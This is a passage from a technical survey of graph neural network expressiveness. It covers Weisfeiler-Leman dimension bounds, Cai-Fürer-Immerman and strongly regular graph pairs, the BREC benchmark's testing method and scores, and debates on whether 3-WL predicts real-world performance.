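| 7-clique | 224 | 7-WL | more than 3 |

The result in the last row required 1,848,224 subgraphs per graph. Castrillo Velilla presents the pattern of one deletion per level as an empirical finding and leaves open whether it continues.

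The structure of the graphs suggests why this pattern occurs. Fixing a vertex in one gadget constrains its neighbours, so that the neighbourhood graphs from the two graphs form a pair of the same kind over a clique with one vertex fewer. In the 16-vertex pair, the neighbourhood graphs are two triangles and a 6-cycle, which are the pair over the 3-clique. In the 40-vertex pair over the 5-clique, they are the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. PPGN cannot separate these two, so running it inside 1-hop egonets fails on the 40-vertex pair, although the egonets are not isomorphic.

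### The egonet theorem and its proof

If the base graph is large and sparse instead of a clique, egonets fail even with an encoder that distinguishes all non-isomorphic egonets. Zhao and colleagues state a theorem that, for every k ≥ 3, there are two graphs that neither k-WL nor Subgraph-1-WL with such an encoder and egonets of radius up to 4 can separate.

The proof in the first version by Zhao and colleagues is incorrect. Its argument is that the twist changes two edges and that no egonet of radius 4 or less can contain both. A gadget with three edges and a twist on edge 1 is a counterexample. The vertex m(12) is adjacent to a₂ and a₁, and m(23) is adjacent to a₂ and b₁. Both a₁ and b₁ are therefore at distance 2 from a₂, and their neighbours across the twisted edge are at distance 3, so the 3-hop egonet of a₂ contains both changed edges.

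The theorem is still true, because one can move the twist out of the egonet. Take a large base graph that has high treewidth and stays connected when any single vertex is removed, such as a square grid. Let x be a vertex whose egonet contains the twist. Swaps along a path in the base graph that avoids the gadget of x can move the twist to an edge far from x while leaving x in place. The egonet of x is then the same as in the untwisted graph.

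This covers the first round, and the rest follow by induction. Suppose that after t rounds, every vertex has the same colour in the untwisted graph as in each graph with one twist, wherever the twist is. For any vertex x, we can move the twist out of x's egonet without changing the colour x gets in the next round. The egonet then has the same edges as in the untwisted graph and, by assumption, the same colours. Therefore, x gets the same new colour in both graphs, and the two graphs have the same colours in every round.

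The argument extends beyond radius 4 to any fixed radius, as long as the base graph is large enough. The 12-cycle and the pair of 6-cycles are a small example, with a 6-cycle as the base graph. In the 16-vertex pair, each gadget is next to all the others, so the twist cannot be moved out of an egonet's reach, and egonets detect it.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman dimension

The Weisfeiler-Leman dimension of a graph is the smallest k for which k-FWL separates it from every graph not isomorphic to it. In the graph-learning numbering, a graph of dimension d needs (d + 1)-WL. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph both have dimension 3. They are the only two graphs with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2), and 2-FWL separates them from all graphs with other parameters, but separating them from each other takes 3-FWL.

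The Weisfeiler-Leman dimension of Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs can grow in proportion to the number of vertices. *Bounding the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension via a Depth Analysis of I/R-Trees* (2024) uses base graphs with three edges at every vertex and treewidth at least N/24 − 1, where N is the number of base vertices. Each gadget in the compact version has four vertices, so the resulting graphs have n = 4N vertices, and k-FWL cannot distinguish them for any k below n/96 − 1. *An Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension* (2024) raises the coefficient of n from about 0.0104 to 0.0105.

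The strongly regular graphs with good known bounds have much smaller dimensions. *A large family of strongly regular graphs with small Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* (2023), by Cai, Guo, Gavrilyuk and Ponomarenko, proves that a large family has dimension at most 4, so 5-WL identifies every graph in it. *The automorphism groups and identification of some Generalized Paley Graphs* (2025) studies graphs whose vertices are the elements of a finite field, and finds strongly regular ones with dimension between 3 and 5. For the lower bound, it counts strongly regular graphs with the same parameters to show that they are not all isomorphic.

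The same contrast appears in the BREC benchmark. Yang and Huang report that 4-WL separates all 70 strongly regular pairs but only 80 of the 100 Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs. 3-WL separates 60 of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs. Running 3-WL on the line graphs helped with every strongly regular pair, but it does not increase the number of Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs separated.

Graphs with a lot of symmetry can still have large dimension. Circulant graphs have a symmetry that moves all the vertices around in a single cycle. In *A lower bound for the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension of circulant graphs*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for infinitely many n, some circulant graph on n vertices has dimension at least c√(log n), where c is a positive constant.

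### Is there a bound for all strongly regular graphs?

The known bounds on the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension of all strongly regular graphs come from isomorphism algorithms and still grow with n. The older algorithms use individualisation and refinement, which gives each of b chosen vertices its own colour and then runs 1-WL. If every vertex ends up with its own colour, a program can test isomorphism by trying all choices of b vertices in the other graph, of which there are at most nᵇ. The dimension is then at most b + 2. *A large family of strongly regular graphs with small Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* recalls this bound and slightly strengthens it.

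László Babai analysed this method for strongly regular graphs in 1980. Daniel Spielman improved the bound in 1996, and Chen, Sun and Teng improved it again in 2013. That same year, Babai, Chen and colleagues obtained a faster algorithm by adding group theory (*Faster Canonical Forms For Strongly Regular Graphs*). In the table, Õ omits factors that are powers of log n.

| Algorithm | Running time | Resulting bound on the dimension |
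|---|---|---|
| Babai, 1980 | exp(Õ(n^(1/2))) | Õ(n^(1/2)) |
| Spielman, 1996 | exp(Õ(n^(1/3))) | Õ(n^(1/3)) |
| Chen, Sun and Teng, 2013 | exp(Õ(n^(9/37))) | Õ(n^(9/37)) |
| Babai and colleagues, 2013 | exp(Õ(n^(1/5))) | none |
| Babai, 2016, for all graphs | quasipolynomial | none |

The last two algorithms give no bound on the dimension because they rely partly on group theory. Babai's 2016 algorithm uses k-WL with k of order log n, as *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in $O(n)$ Rounds* notes, but only as one of its steps.

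The bounds of Spielman and of Chen, Sun and Teng leave out some easily recognised graphs, including the rook's graphs of larger boards. On a v × v board, two rows with no individualised square remain interchangeable, so at least v − 1 = √n − 1 vertices must be individualised. But for boards 6 × 6 or larger, the parameters already determine the graph, so its dimension is only 2. The number of vertices to individualise can therefore be much larger than the dimension.

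None of these results gives a constant bound for all strongly regular graphs, and whether one exists appears to be open. Babai's *On the Automorphism Groups of Strongly Regular Graphs I* gives evidence that isomorphism is easier to test for these graphs than for graphs in general. It proves that no polynomial-time "categorical" reduction can turn general graph isomorphism into isomorphism of strongly regular graphs, and all known reductions between isomorphism problems are of this type.

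Graphs with a high WL dimension can still be easy for other algorithms. In the compact Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs whose base graph has three edges at every vertex, each vertex has only six neighbours. Eugene Luks's group-theoretic algorithm tests isomorphism in polynomial time for graphs with any fixed limit on the number of neighbours per vertex, so it separates these pairs efficiently, although no k-WL with a fixed k separates them all.

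## What 3-WL measures, on benchmark pairs and on real data

*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) introduced BREC, a benchmark of 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that has become a common test for graph neural networks. 3-WL separates 270 of these pairs and fails to separate the other 130, which include every strongly regular pair. In real datasets, even the weaker 1-WL test separates nearly all graphs, so a network with a higher BREC score may not make better predictions.

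### The 400 pairs

Older test sets were hardly useful for ranking networks. Only three of the 600 pairs in EXP are essentially different, and the graphs in SR25 all belong to one family, so most networks separate either all the pairs in a set or none of them. Wang and Zhang combined several kinds of pairs that 1-WL fails to separate.

| Group | Pairs | Graphs | Pairs that 3-WL separates |
|---|---|---|---|
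| Basic | 60 | ten vertices, degrees not all equal | 60 |
| Regular: simple | 50 | six to ten vertices, all of the same degree | 50 |
| Regular: strongly regular | 50 | 16 to 35 vertices | 0 |
| Regular: 4-vertex condition | 20 | strongly regular | 0 |
| Regular: distance-regular | 20 | equal intersection arrays | 0 |
| Extension | 100 | pairs between 1-WL and 3-WL in difficulty | 100 |
| Cai-Fürer-Immerman (CFI) | 100 | up to 198 vertices | 60 |

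Wang and Zhang found the Basic pairs by running 1-WL on all 11.7 million connected graphs with ten vertices. Only 83,074 of these graphs, or 0.7%, had the same output as another graph, and they drew the 60 pairs at random from this group.

The CFI pairs come from base graphs with three to seven vertices, and 20 of them defeat even 4-WL.

### Telling a separation from a rounding error

Because of rounding errors, a network's outputs for two tied graphs are rarely exactly equal. Many earlier tests counted two graphs as separated if the outputs differed by more than a fixed cut-off, such as 0.0001. BREC instead checks whether the outputs for two graphs differ by more than the outputs for renumbered copies of one graph. For each pair G and H, the procedure is as follows:

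1. Train a new copy of the network to push its outputs for G and H apart.
2. Renumber the vertices of both graphs at random 32 times. Subtract the output for each copy of H from the output for a copy of G, which gives 32 difference vectors with 16 entries each.
3. Compute T² = 32 · d̄ᵀS⁻¹d̄, where d̄ is the average difference vector and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the 32 vectors vary. T² is large if the average difference is large compared with this variation.
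4. Compute T² again, using renumbered copies of G in place of H.

The network separates the pair only if T² is above 72.34 in step 3 and below it in step 4. This threshold comes from Hotelling's test, which checks whether a set of vectors could come from a distribution with mean zero. If the network's outputs for the two graphs differ only by normally distributed rounding errors, T² exceeds the threshold 5% of the time.

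An error rate of 5% would allow up to 20 false separations in 400 pairs, but the real rate seems to be much lower. Wang and Zhang accept a network's results only if it passes step 4 on every graph, and a network with a 5% chance of failing on each graph would almost never do that. PPGN, which in theory can separate only pairs that 3-WL separates, also separated 50 Regular pairs, the same number as 3-WL.

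A fixed cut-off is much less reliable. The table shows how many of the 400 pairs each network appeared to separate with a cut-off of 0.0001, and how often it appeared to separate a graph from a renumbered copy of itself.

| Network | Different graphs, fixed cut-off | Same graph, fixed cut-off | Different graphs, BREC test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | 392 | 189 | 233 |
| GNN-AK | 234 | 18 | 222 |
| GSN | 260 | 4 | 254 |
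| DropGNN | 400 | 400 | 177 |

PPGN can separate at most the 270 pairs that 3-WL separates, so at least 122 of its 392 apparent separations are false. Raising the cut-off to 0.1 still leaves 339 apparent separations. DropGNN deletes vertices at random, so its output on the same graph changes from run to run.

The training in step 1 uses the same pair as the test. BREC therefore measures whether training can find parameters that separate two given graphs, not how well the network separates graphs it has not seen. Skipping the training can greatly lower the score. DS-GNN separated 80 pairs with random parameters and 222 after training, but GSN separated 254 either way.

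Training one network per pair also takes a lot of computation. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) reports results for only 260 pairs because the most symmetric graphs took too much time and memory. Some newer work uses checks that need less computation. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) tests an untrained method with a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ and evaluates each graph under three random renumberings. The renumberings matter more than the exact cut-off because they can reveal differences that come from rounding.

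### Scores by group

Most of the scores below come from Wang and Zhang, the FloydNet scores from *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026), and the score for line graphs from Yang.

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| DSS-GNN | 58 | 48 | 100 | 15 | 221 |
| GNN-AK | 60 | 50 | 97 | 15 | 222 |
| Network at the SSWL level | 60 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 248 |
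| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| GSN, patterns of up to four vertices | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
| KP-GNN | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| FloydNet | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| FloydNet with KP-GNN's features | 60 | 106 | 100 | 60 | 326 |
| 3-WL on line graphs | 60 | 139 | 100 | 60 | 359 |
| 3-FloydNet | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 380 |
| 4-FloydNet | 60 | 140 | 100 | 99 | 399 |

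The vertex-based methods with 1-WL encoders (DSS-GNN, GNN-AK and the SSWL network) separate at most the 50 simple regular pairs in the Regular group. This agrees with the theorem that 3-WL bounds them. *Spectral Graph Neural Networks are Incomplete on Graphs with a Simple Spectrum* (2025) tested two methods that use eigenvectors, and both also separated 50 pairs, or 35.7% of the Regular group.

Three of the older networks do better on regular graphs. GSN can count 4-cliques. I²-GNN marks a vertex and one of its neighbours, which singles out an edge, as edge deletion does. KP-GNN uses the edges among the vertices at each distance from a given vertex. GSN separates 99 regular pairs, and at most 50 of those are simple ones, so counting 4-cliques must separate at least 49 of the 90 regular pairs that 3-WL cannot.

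Like PPGN, FloydNet updates ordered pairs of vertices as 2-FWL does, but it takes an average over each third vertex w, using learned weights. Averaging can discard how often a value occurs, so Yu and colleagues prove only that FloydNet is no stronger than 3-WL. On BREC, it separates exactly the same pairs of graphs as 3-WL. PPGN has the same upper bound but separates only 23 of the 60 CFI pairs that 3-WL separates, so the shortfall comes from its design or training, not from colouring pairs of vertices.

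The larger versions of FloydNet store vectors for triples or quadruples of vertices, and on BREC they distinguish the same pairs of graphs as 4-WL and 5-WL, respectively. This takes a lot of computation. On the largest BREC graph, which has 198 vertices, a layer of 4-FloydNet processes about 300 billion combinations of a quadruple and an additional vertex, while a layer of FloydNet processes 7.8 million combinations of a pair and an additional vertex.

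Running 3-WL on line graphs separates 89 more pairs than running it on the original graphs. These are the 70 strongly regular pairs and 19 of the 20 distance-regular ones.

### What the total hides

KP-GNN and 3-WL separate nearly the same number of pairs, 275 and 270, but not all the same ones. KP-GNN separates 56 more regular pairs, and 3-WL separates 49 more CFI pairs. Yu and colleagues combined these strengths by giving FloydNet features computed by KP-GNN, which raised its total to 326.

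The ranking also depends on how many pairs of each kind Wang and Zhang chose to include. GSN would beat 3-WL by 254 pairs to 210 without the CFI group, while 3-WL would win by 220 to 155 without the Regular group. The two methods are incomparable, meaning that each separates some pairs the other cannot.

The share of pairs that 3-WL separates also depends on whether large graphs are included. *Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy* (2026) used only the 219 BREC pairs with at most 25 vertices. A version of 3-WL that colours sets of vertices separated 211 of them, or 96%, compared with 67.5% for 3-WL on all of BREC. The selection contains only one CFI pair, and the eight pairs it did not separate are all regular.

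To save time and memory, Wang and Zhang did not run I²-GNN or GSN on the 20 pairs with the 4-vertex condition or on the 40 hardest CFI pairs. They counted these pairs as failures, so some zeros in the scores are for untested pairs. They argue that this cannot overestimate a network, but it may underestimate one. They also computed how many pairs an idealised version of each network separates. For I²-GNN this is 301, compared with its score of 281.

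Other networks fall much further short of their idealised versions. DropGNN separates 177 pairs out of a possible 251. OSAN, which selects random subgraphs, separates 148 but could in principle separate all 400. The idealised test for DSS-GNN should separate every pair that the one for DS-GNN does, but it separates only 232 pairs to the other's 243, which looks wrong. Perhaps one of the tests stopped before its colours were stable.

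A high total does not even require a neural network. Von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, separated 292 pairs with just four numbers per graph:

- the radius, which is the smallest distance within which some vertex can reach all others;
- the mean commute time, which is the average time a random walk takes to go from one vertex to another and back;
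- the magnitude, which is computed from all distances in the graph;
- the analytic torsion, which is computed from the cliques of every size and how they contain one another.

These four numbers separate 120 of the 140 regular pairs, 70 more than 3-WL. The gain must come from the analytic torsion. For strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, the distances and the matrix equation for A² determine the other three numbers, and a similar argument applies to the distance-regular pairs. The four numbers separate only 12 of the CFI pairs.

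### How often 1-WL ties on real graphs

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran 1-WL on eleven common datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. The test started from vertex labels, such as atom types, where a dataset had them. It separated all non-isomorphic graphs in eight of the datasets after one round, and in ten after three rounds. The exception was MUTAG, a small set of molecules, where it identified 158 of the 164 distinct graphs (96.3%).

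Duplicates are a bigger problem in some of these datasets. In IMDB-M, 81% of the graphs have an isomorphic copy elsewhere in the dataset. If two isomorphic graphs belong to different classes, any method that uses only the graph will misclassify at least one of them, so a stronger test cannot help.

Pairs of strongly regular graphs with the same parameters cannot occur among ordinary organic molecules, because a carbon atom has at most four neighbours and the graphs in such a pair have at least six neighbours per vertex. In a connected strongly regular graph that is not complete, any two vertices are at most two steps apart, so a graph with k neighbours per vertex has at most 1 + k + k(k − 1) = k² + 1 vertices. For k up to 5, this is at most 26 vertices, and no parameter set with k below 6 on up to 36 vertices has more than one graph.

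1-WL cannot separate some pairs of molecules. Decalin has two rings of six carbon atoms that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two rings of five carbon atoms joined by a bond. Ignoring hydrogen, each molecule has two adjacent atoms with three neighbours, four atoms next to one of these, and four atoms farther away. 1-WL gives both molecules the same colours. 3-WL separates them because it can count 6-cycles, which only decalin has.

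### Does separating more graphs improve predictions?

A 2021 result suggested that a network can improve on molecular data without separating any strongly regular graphs. Zhao and colleagues found that running GIN inside egonets left it at chance on SR25 but reduced its error on the ZINC molecules from 0.163 to 0.080. The error on ZINC probably fell because a 3-hop egonet, their default for such encoders, contains the whole of any six-membered ring through its root, and these rings matter in chemistry.

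Von Moos and colleagues recently tested this relationship on 26 datasets. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and gave it different descriptions of each graph:

- the sum of its vertex features;
- features gathered over several steps from neighbours, which imitates message passing and is no stronger than 1-WL;
- a large set of graph invariants;
- the four invariants from the BREC experiment.

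They also combined the feature descriptions with the invariants. Gathering features from neighbours already captured much of the useful structure. On the molecular datasets BBBP and PCQM4Mv2, this improved on the plain sum, but adding the invariants brought almost no further gain. On BACE, another molecular dataset, the plain sum did as well as gathered features and invariants together.

The four invariants and the large set each separate 292 BREC pairs, yet the large set gave better predictions. Von Moos and colleagues conclude that BREC scores poorly predict performance on real tasks. This is a fair conclusion about BREC, but it does not show that expressive power is irrelevant. The large set contains the four invariants, so it separates every pair they do, and it may separate many pairs outside BREC that they do not. It also gives XGBoost more input features, which can help even if they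 separate no additional pairs.

Their simple models were competitive with much more complex ones. On three widely used benchmark collections, gathered features with invariants were not significantly worse than the best published method, and on new datasets about maximum flow through a network they beat all published results. Invariants did not help everywhere. They performed poorly on their own on ZINC, and in CIFAR10 every graph is an image turned into the same grid of pixels, so the graphs differ only in their features.

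### Is 3-WL a useful yardstick?

The main argument for 3-WL is that its limits hold for every network it bounds, regardless of size or training. For example, no PPGN can count 4-cliques in every graph. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (Flora, Black and colleagues, 2026) calls such results a "principled proxy" for how sensitive a model is to structure.

Critics reply that these limits rarely matter in practice. Zopf concludes from the eleven datasets that expressive power does not hold back message-passing networks. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) also finds that 1-WL separates effectively all non-isomorphic graphs in many benchmarks.

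But separating the graphs in a dataset is easier than computing the property that determines their labels. Suppose the task is to recognise molecules with a six-membered ring, and the dataset contains decalin but not bicyclopentyl. 1-WL may separate every graph in the dataset, and a message-passing network may fit all the labels. The network must still produce the same output for bicyclopentyl as for decalin, which is wrong. Flora and colleagues make the general point that real tasks may depend on pattern counts or long-range connections, which a model that separates all graphs in a benchmark does not necessarily capture. How much this matters depends on whether the model encounters such molecules in use.

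Another objection is that 3-WL is too coarse. It cannot distinguish any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, so it cannot show which pairs are harder to tell apart. It also tests only whether two graphs differ, not by how much. For many tasks, a useful description of a graph should change only slightly when the graph does, for example when one edge is removed. Subramonian and colleagues point out that the Weisfeiler-Leman tests do not guarantee this.

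Researchers disagree on whether expressive power includes mapping similar graphs to similar outputs. Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 18 people who work on graph learning, and ten said that it does while eight said that it does not. In an earlier open question, most had defined expressive power as the ability to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart. The sample is small, but it suggests that some people read more into a position in the WL hierarchy than the proofs support.

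The third objection concerns generalisation, or how well a trained model does on new graphs. A program that gave each isomorphism class of graphs its own random code would separate all non-isomorphic graphs, but the codes would be useless for predicting anything about graphs outside the training data. Zopf likewise notes that a model must be expressive enough to fit the task, but that this does not ensure it generalises.

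Flora and colleagues give one example where studying separation led to better models, though nobody in this debate seems to claim that separation is enough for good predictions. Many networks receive positional encodings, which are extra inputs that describe where vertices lie in the graph. Some encodings use eigenvectors, and others count walks between vertices. In their complete form, both types are equally strong and lie between 1-WL and 3-WL, so neither separates strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. To save time, people usually keep only the first few eigenvectors or walk lengths.

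Flora and colleagues prove that the shortened encodings are no longer equally strong, since each can separate graphs that the other cannot. A shortened eigenvector encoding can even fail to separate graphs that 1-WL separates. They therefore recommend mixing the two types, and in their experiments on real datasets a mixture did better than either type alone. We could not have predicted this from the complete encodings' place in the WL hierarchy.

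### Measuring which patterns a model can count

A model can also be tested on which patterns it can count, rather than on how many pairs it separates. This makes it easier to match a model to a task, since a chemist may need 6-cycles and someone studying social networks may need cliques. Yu and colleagues report such a test for cycles and cycles with chords. When predicting counts for whole graphs, a message-passing network had average errors between 0.146 and 0.358, depending on the pattern, while FloydNet's errors were at most 0.001.

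A model can do well on a counting test without being able to count the pattern in every graph. Wang and Zhang warn that ordinary test graphs can contain misleading correlations. In random graphs, for example, the number of 4-cliques tends to rise with the number of edges, so a model can predict it fairly well without finding any cliques. Strongly regular graphs with the same parameters rule out this shortcut because they have the same numbers of edges, triangles and other simple patterns.

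*Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a complete measure. It describes a model by the set of patterns whose homomorphism counts the model can determine, so two models can be compared by their sets. The set contains the patterns of treewidth at most 2 for 3-WL, and the forests, which are graphs without cycles, for 1-WL.

A subgraph method that marks one vertex and runs 1-WL can fix where one vertex of a pattern goes and count the ways to place the rest, provided the rest is a forest. The table shows what is left of three patterns after removing vertices.

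| Pattern | After removing one vertex | After removing two adjacent vertices | Number of marked vertices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | an edge (forest) | a single vertex (forest) | 1 |
| 6-cycle | a path (forest) | a path (forest) | 1 |
| 4-clique | a triangle (not a forest) | an edge (forest) | 2 |

Every pattern that becomes a forest when one vertex is removed has treewidth at most 2, so all strongly regular graphs with the same parameters contain it the same number of times. Marking the two ends of an edge makes it possible to count 4-cliques. Removing two non-adjacent vertices from K₃,₃, the pattern that separates the 40-vertex graphs W(3) and Q(4,3), leaves a forest.

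Von Moos and colleagues note that adding local homomorphism counts to PPGN raised the number of BREC pairs it separates from 233 to 305 (76.25%). They add that homomorphism counts without such a network do not separate many BREC pairs.

Zhang and colleagues report that network performance aligned well with this measure on both synthetic and real tasks. That result does not contradict the BREC finding, because two models can separate the same number of pairs using different patterns, and it may be that only one captures a pattern the task depends on.

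### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Unlike a WL test, it depends on how far apart the model places graphs with different labels. For a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, the margin γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. If all examples lie within a ball of radius R, the classical bounds depend on R²/γ², and a smaller ratio gives a tighter bound.

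Strongly regular graphs show when extra expressive power improves this ratio. If two of them have the same parameters but different labels, any description bounded by 3-WL maps both to the same point, so no boundary can separate them and there is no margin. If the labels depend on 4-cliques, adding the 4-clique count to the description separates the graphs. For the 16-vertex pair, the count is 8 in one graph and 0 in the other, which allows a margin of 4.

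If the labels depend on something else, adding the same number can increase R without increasing γ, which makes the guarantee worse. A more expressive model can therefore generalise better or worse than a weaker one, depending on whether the extra information is related to the labels. A model's position in the WL hierarchy does not show which case applies, because the hierarchy is defined without reference to the labels.

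*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) studies when more expressive power helps in this sense. It compares ordinary 1-WL with versions that also receive pattern counts, using five common datasets without their vertex and edge labels. It also uses random graphs with 20 vertices, where the class of a graph is its number of triangles, 4-cycles, 5-cycles or 4-cliques. Since these classes depend on a known pattern, one can compare adding the relevant count with adding an irrelevant one. BREC does not allow this comparison, since its pairs have no labels apart from being different.
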